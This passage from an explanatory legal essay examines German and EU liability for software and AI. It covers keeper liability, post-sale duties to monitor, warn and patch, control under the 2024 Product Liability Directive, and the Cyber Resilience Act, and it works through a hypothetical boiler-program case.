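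The keeper's liability matters most when no one else is liable. In Spindler's analysis, a driver who has checked and updated the system and watched it on the road may not be negligent when it does something unforeseeable. The carmaker may not be liable either, if it also could not have foreseen the danger. The keeper, and in practice the keeper's insurer, still has to pay. Hospitals have no equivalent liability for dosing systems, so a patient harmed by an unforeseeable error may get no compensation.

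Spindler therefore thought that victims of self-driving cars were much better off than people harmed by other kinds of IT, and he called for reform in areas that did not already have risk-based liability. In those areas, he suggested combining official supervision, liability and technical standards for technologies that nobody can fully control, and cited his BSI study in support.

He also considered the objection that such liability discourages innovation. He accepted it for early industrialisation, but pointed out that cars had spread to millions of users despite the rule. Ceilings on damages keep the risk insurable, and insurers who pool many claims learn what goes wrong and can put pressure on manufacturers. His reply works for cars, but it is less clear that it applies to products with small markets and no accident statistics, where an insurer would have little to base a premium on.

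Spindler (2019) returned to the subject for robots and connected devices in *User Liability and Strict Liability in the Internet of Things*. The chapter is one of several on whether operators or users of autonomous systems should bear a special liability of their own. In their introduction to the volume, Lohsse and colleagues are far from sure that strict liability is appropriate for AI. They stress that when many actors and connected devices are involved, it may be impossible to find out what caused the damage. Risk-based liability does not solve this problem, because the victim still has to show whose device caused the harm.

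Causation is also harder to establish in medicine. When a car hits a pedestrian, the cause of the injury is usually clear, but a patient who gets worse after a computer-suggested dose may have been getting worse anyway. If liability did not depend on a defect, a court would have to decide which bad outcomes count as harm from the system. Wagner focuses on who can still make the system safer, which is usually the manufacturer, whereas the keeper's liability that Spindler defended falls first on the person who chose to use it. Keeper's liability is easier for victims, who can find the hospital more readily than a chain of software suppliers, but hospitals can do little about the code.

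The idea had strong political support for a time. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, capped at €2 million for death and injury. Buiten and Pullen (2022), in *Towards a Liability Framework for AI in Europe*, argue that a suitable regime must start from how AI differs from other systems, and single out its new ways of solving problems and its partly autonomous decisions. On that view, the label "AI" is a poor reason to impose strict liability for a system with neither feature.

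In September 2022 the Commission proposed a milder measure, the AI Liability Directive, which would have left fault-based liability to national law and only made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission postponed the question of strict liability for operators to a review five years later.

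Spindler (2023), in *Different Approaches for Liability of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that this proposal relied mostly on national liability law, and argued for a stricter model. He called the companion proposal on product liability seemingly revolutionary because it treated software as a product. This description is surprising because he had held for 25 years that much software was already a product. It best fits hosted software, which he had classed as a service.

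The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. This also ended the planned review of strict liability for operators. A patient who sues the software company can use the new presumptions in the product liability directive, but if she sues the hospital for using the system carelessly, she has to rely on German law alone.

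## Monitoring, warnings and updates after sale

A company may release a program that nobody could have faulted at the time and later learn that it is dangerous. The Product Liability Act of 1989 gives an injured person no claim for what the company does after that, because under § 3 the court asks how safe the product had to be when the producer put it into circulation. A product does not become defective because the company ignores later complaints.

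Spindler therefore placed the duties after sale under fault-based liability in § 823(1) BGB (BSI study, para. 127 onwards). German courts had developed a duty to monitor products under this provision long before software became an issue. In 1981 the Federal Court of Justice decided two cases about fungicides for apple scab, to which the fungus had become resistant. The court held that a maker must monitor how its product performs in use. It may have to warn people even if the product has merely become ineffective, because those who rely on it neglect other precautions. A virus scanner that no longer recognises new viruses is a close software parallel.

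The old Act still matters for some events after the first sale, because each copy is judged as of the date it reaches the market. If the company keeps selling the program after the flaw becomes known, the later copies are defective when they reach the market. Under Spindler's storage test, an update that the user downloads and keeps would also be a separate product, so the company could be liable without fault if the update introduces a new error. The Act does not cover a failure to issue a warning or an update.

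### From bug reports to recall

Spindler expected software companies to monitor their products with extra care because bugs are unavoidable. This is reasonable because the law lets a company release a program with errors that nobody could have found, so the company should at least watch for them after sale.

Monitoring begins with collecting reports of flaws and passing them to someone who can assess them. A support desk that closes complaints one by one may never notice that 40 hospitals have reported the same odd dose. Under German law, makers are also expected to look for problems themselves, for example in trade journals and test reports. For software, public databases of known security holes are another obvious source.

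The duty can extend to other companies' products. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice considered the death of a motorcyclist who had fitted another firm's handlebar fairing, which made the motorcycle unstable at speed. The court expected the motorcycle's maker to watch for dangers from common accessories. This matters a good deal for software because programs nearly always run alongside other programs. Although a company can't test every combination, it can find out which ones its customers use.

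Spindler thought the company had to warn people as soon as there was a serious suspicion of danger to life or health, without waiting for proof. Two unexplained overdoses of the same drug would probably be enough to require a warning about the dosing program, even if no engineer had reproduced the error. If only property is at risk, the company has more time to investigate.

Security holes complicate this, because a public warning also informs attackers. Spindler gave companies some discretion over whether to publish one. That makes sense while a company is preparing a patch and nobody else seems to know about the hole, but less sense once attackers are using it, since silence then only keeps users ignorant. A company with few customers also has the easier option of warning them directly, as the maker of the dosing program could do by phoning the hospitals.

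Recall is the most drastic of these duties. A carmaker calls cars into a garage, while a software company would tell users to remove the program or would disable it remotely. Disabling it can also be dangerous if hospital patients depend on it.

These duties are hard to enforce. A person injured by a defect that existed at release benefits from the reversed burden of proof in the 1968 fowl pest case, but the courts do not extend this fully to monitoring. According to the Munich private lawyers Beate Gsell and Ann-Kristin Mayrhofer, in their chapter of Ebers, Gsell and colleagues (2025), *Neue europäische Produkthaftung*, the claimant must prove that the danger was recognisable at the time and that the maker had reasonable means of averting it. The maker can then still try to show that it did not have this knowledge and was not obliged to obtain it. A patient would therefore need to know a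 good deal about what information the company had received and when.

### Does tort law require free patches?

Spindler distinguished monitoring from support. Monitoring protects people from a dangerous product, while support keeps the product usable, and customers normally pay for it. This distinction rests on a basic division in German private law, in which tort law protects a person's body and other property from harm and contract law protects the value of what the person bought.

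Suppose the company warns the hospital, which stops using the dosing program. The patients are now safe, but the hospital has paid for software it can't use. A free patch would restore what the hospital bought, so on this reasoning any right to one has to come from its contract. Under Spindler's distinction, § 823(1) therefore gives no general right to free patches and sets no fixed period for which a maker would owe them. The duty to watch and warn, however, continues after the support contract ends, because the patients' safety never depended on that contract. The law can still expect less effort for an old program that hardly anyone uses.

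In December 2008, a year after the BSI study, the Federal Court of Justice took a similar approach to electrically adjustable care beds. A long-term care insurer wanted the manufacturer to pay for refitting beds that had turned out dangerous. The court rejected the claim. The manufacturer had to avert the danger, but it did not have to supply a safe bed at its own expense if a warning was enough. The court allowed exceptions, for instance where users were likely to ignore the warning and endanger other people.

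The comparison with beds is weaker for software. Any competent workshop can fit a new part to a bed, but the hospital has no source code and usually no right to change the program, so often only the company can remove the danger. Once the company has written a patch, sending it to another thousand customers costs almost nothing.

A warning may also do little to protect the person at risk. The company warns the hospital, but the program may injure a patient who never hears of the warning. The hospital may keep using the program if it has no replacement ready. This objection is stronger because it accepts Spindler's distinction. Tort law protects the patient's health, so a patch that prevents her injury does more than give the hospital the product it paid for. The exception in the care bed case would cover some of these situations.

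Companies can object that they cannot maintain every version of every program forever, and that buyers of the current version would end up paying for the old ones. This is a good argument against an unlimited duty, but a weaker one against a duty to offer a patch when health is at risk and a warning will not work. Even under that narrower duty, the company could charge for the patch, as long as the price did not stop people from installing it.

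Judges in individual injury cases are badly placed to set a support period for a whole industry. Spindler's wider recommendation to combine liability with official supervision and technical standards fits this problem better than tort law alone.

### Control over the product

Article 11(2) of the 2024 directive stops the maker of a learning system from pleading that a defect arose after release. The same rule applies to a faulty update, or to the lack of an update needed to maintain safety, if the update was within the manufacturer's control. Control includes updates that the manufacturer supplies itself and those it authorises someone else to supply.

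Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, sees here a general principle that "liability follows control". On this view, the old focus on the day of sale suited products that left the maker's control when they left the factory, but it suits software poorly if the maker can still change it after sale.

A company that is *able* to provide updates has control, as heise online's *Software providers beware* points out, so a website notice that support has ended may change nothing. If the update servers still work and the company still has the code, a court could well find that it still has control.

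The directive does not, however, impose an obligation to provide updates or upgrades, as Recital 51 states. The owner of an insecure program cannot use it to demand a patch, and has no claim under it before any damage occurs. If the missing patch leads to an injury, the manufacturer may have to pay compensation. This potential liability can give a company nearly as much reason to write the patch as a duty would, since many injuries would cost far more than a week of programming. If the program has few remaining users, the company may prefer to take the risk.

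Under Article 7(3), a later update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was unsafe, just as a better rival product would not. Otherwise companies would have a reason not to publish improvements.

### How long sellers and manufacturers owe updates

Other laws do create a duty to update. The Bundestag's petitions committee explains that since 1 January 2022 consumers in Germany have been able to demand the updates that keep a digital product in conformity with the contract, including security updates. Under §§ 327f and 475b BGB, the seller of a program sold outright owes updates for as long as the consumer can reasonably expect them, given the product's type and purpose, rather than for a fixed number of years. The consumer's claim is against the business that sold the product, which may be a shop with no access to the code.

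The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to provide security updates, and a lack of updates can trigger liability under the 2024 directive, according to one of the act's recitals, quoted in Prighter's *Recital 31*. Manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities during a "support period", defined in Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers*. This period must be at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The main duties apply to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027. Medical devices that have their own EU safety rules are outside the act, so it will do more for household devices than for a hospital's dosing program.

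### A flaw found after support has ended

Suppose that in January 2027 a homeowner downloads a program that controls the boiler over the internet. The company ends support in December 2029. In March 2030 a researcher tells the company that outsiders can override the temperature limit. In June 2030 someone does so, and a guest is badly scalded in the shower. The guest, who has no contract with anyone involved, sues the company.

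The 2024 directive governs this sale. The column for the old Act shows what would have happened if that Act still applied.

| What happened | Fault-based law on Spindler's reading | Old Act | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent testing in 2027 would have found the flaw | Liable for negligent design | Liable | Liable |
| Nobody could have found it before 2030, and the company stays silent | Liable if a warning would have prevented the injury | Not liable | Liable if the company still has control |
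| As above, but the company warns users and offers no patch | Probably not liable | Not liable | Probably liable if it still has control |
| As above, but the company offers a patch and the homeowner ignores it | Probably not liable | Not liable | Probably not liable |

The case in the first row is likely to be the most common in practice. Under both no-fault regimes, the company has to prove that the flaw was undiscoverable in 2027, and a researcher's discovery of it in 2030 does not show that. If the company can't prove it, the end of support is irrelevant, because the program was already defective on the day of the download.

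In the second row, the guest has a claim on Spindler's reading but not under the old Act. The company had known of a danger to health for three months, and its duty to warn continued after support ended. But the guest must prove that the homeowner would have acted on a warning, for instance by disconnecting the boiler from the internet. Most people would probably do that if they understood the warning, though a technical notice buried on the company's website might not have reached the homeowner.

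Under the 2024 directive, the result depends on whether the company still had control in 2030. If it could still send an update, the flaw became discoverable while it had control, so the development-risk defence fails. A warning without a patch might affect how much safety people could expect, but it would be odd if an email to the homeowner reduced the protection of a guest who never saw it.

If the company had shut down its update system for good in 2029, its control probably ended then. A&O Shearman notes that the assessment of a defect now covers the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so the court would look no further than 2029. The company could then defend itself by proving that the flaw could not yet have been discovered. Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason to cut off old products completely. The guest could answer that a boiler program with less than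 three years of support was never as safe as people could expect, since boilers last much longer. That argument would be stronger for a copy placed on the market in January 2028, because ending its support in 2029 would normally breach the Cyber Resilience Act.

The outcome in the last row is not certain. According to recital 51, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update if it supplied one and the owner did not install it. But the guest was not the one who ignored the patch, and the flaw had been in the code since 2027. She could argue that her claim concerns this original flaw rather than a missing update. The recital's purpose weighs against that argument, and a court would probably reject it.

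### Whether the duty to warn survives

If control ended in 2029, the guest's best claim may rest on the duty to warn that Spindler discusses, but it isn't certain that EU law still leaves room for it. Article 2(4)(b) of the directive preserves national claims on grounds other than a product's defectiveness. Recital 9 in EUR-Lex's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) mentions liability based on fault, but the article does not.

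The EU Court held in 2002 that member states may not keep a general system of product liability that differs from the directive, but may keep liability that rests on another basis, such as fault. Andreas Spickhoff, another contributor to the 2025 volume, expects German tort claims to continue alongside the new rules as before. Gsell and Mayrhofer are less confident. They argue that labelling these claims "fault" does not settle whether they can continue, because German courts judge a maker's duty of care by nearly the same standard as a product defect and then presume fault. They doubt that a manufacturer still has any real chance of disproving fault for a design defect, in which case fault might add too little to count as a separate basis.

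A 2018 Commission evaluation, cited by Gsell and Mayrhofer, found that injured people relied on contract law in 68% of cases on average, on general tort law in 21%, and on legislation similar to that implementing the 1985 directive in 7%. Wagner defends the German position by citing a 2006 judgment in which the EU Court accepted fault-based liability alongside the directive. Gsell and Mayrhofer reply that the court did not explain what it meant by fault.

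The duty to monitor products after sale seems to be the part of German law most likely to survive alongside the directive. The claim concerns what the company failed to do after the sale, and the injured person has to prove that failure rather than rely on a presumption. The claim overlaps more with the directive while the manufacturer keeps control of the product, because the directive then covers missing updates as well. Once that control ends, a failure to warn looks much more like a separate wrong. If the EU Court disagreed, the guest could have no claim against a company that had known about the danger for three months.
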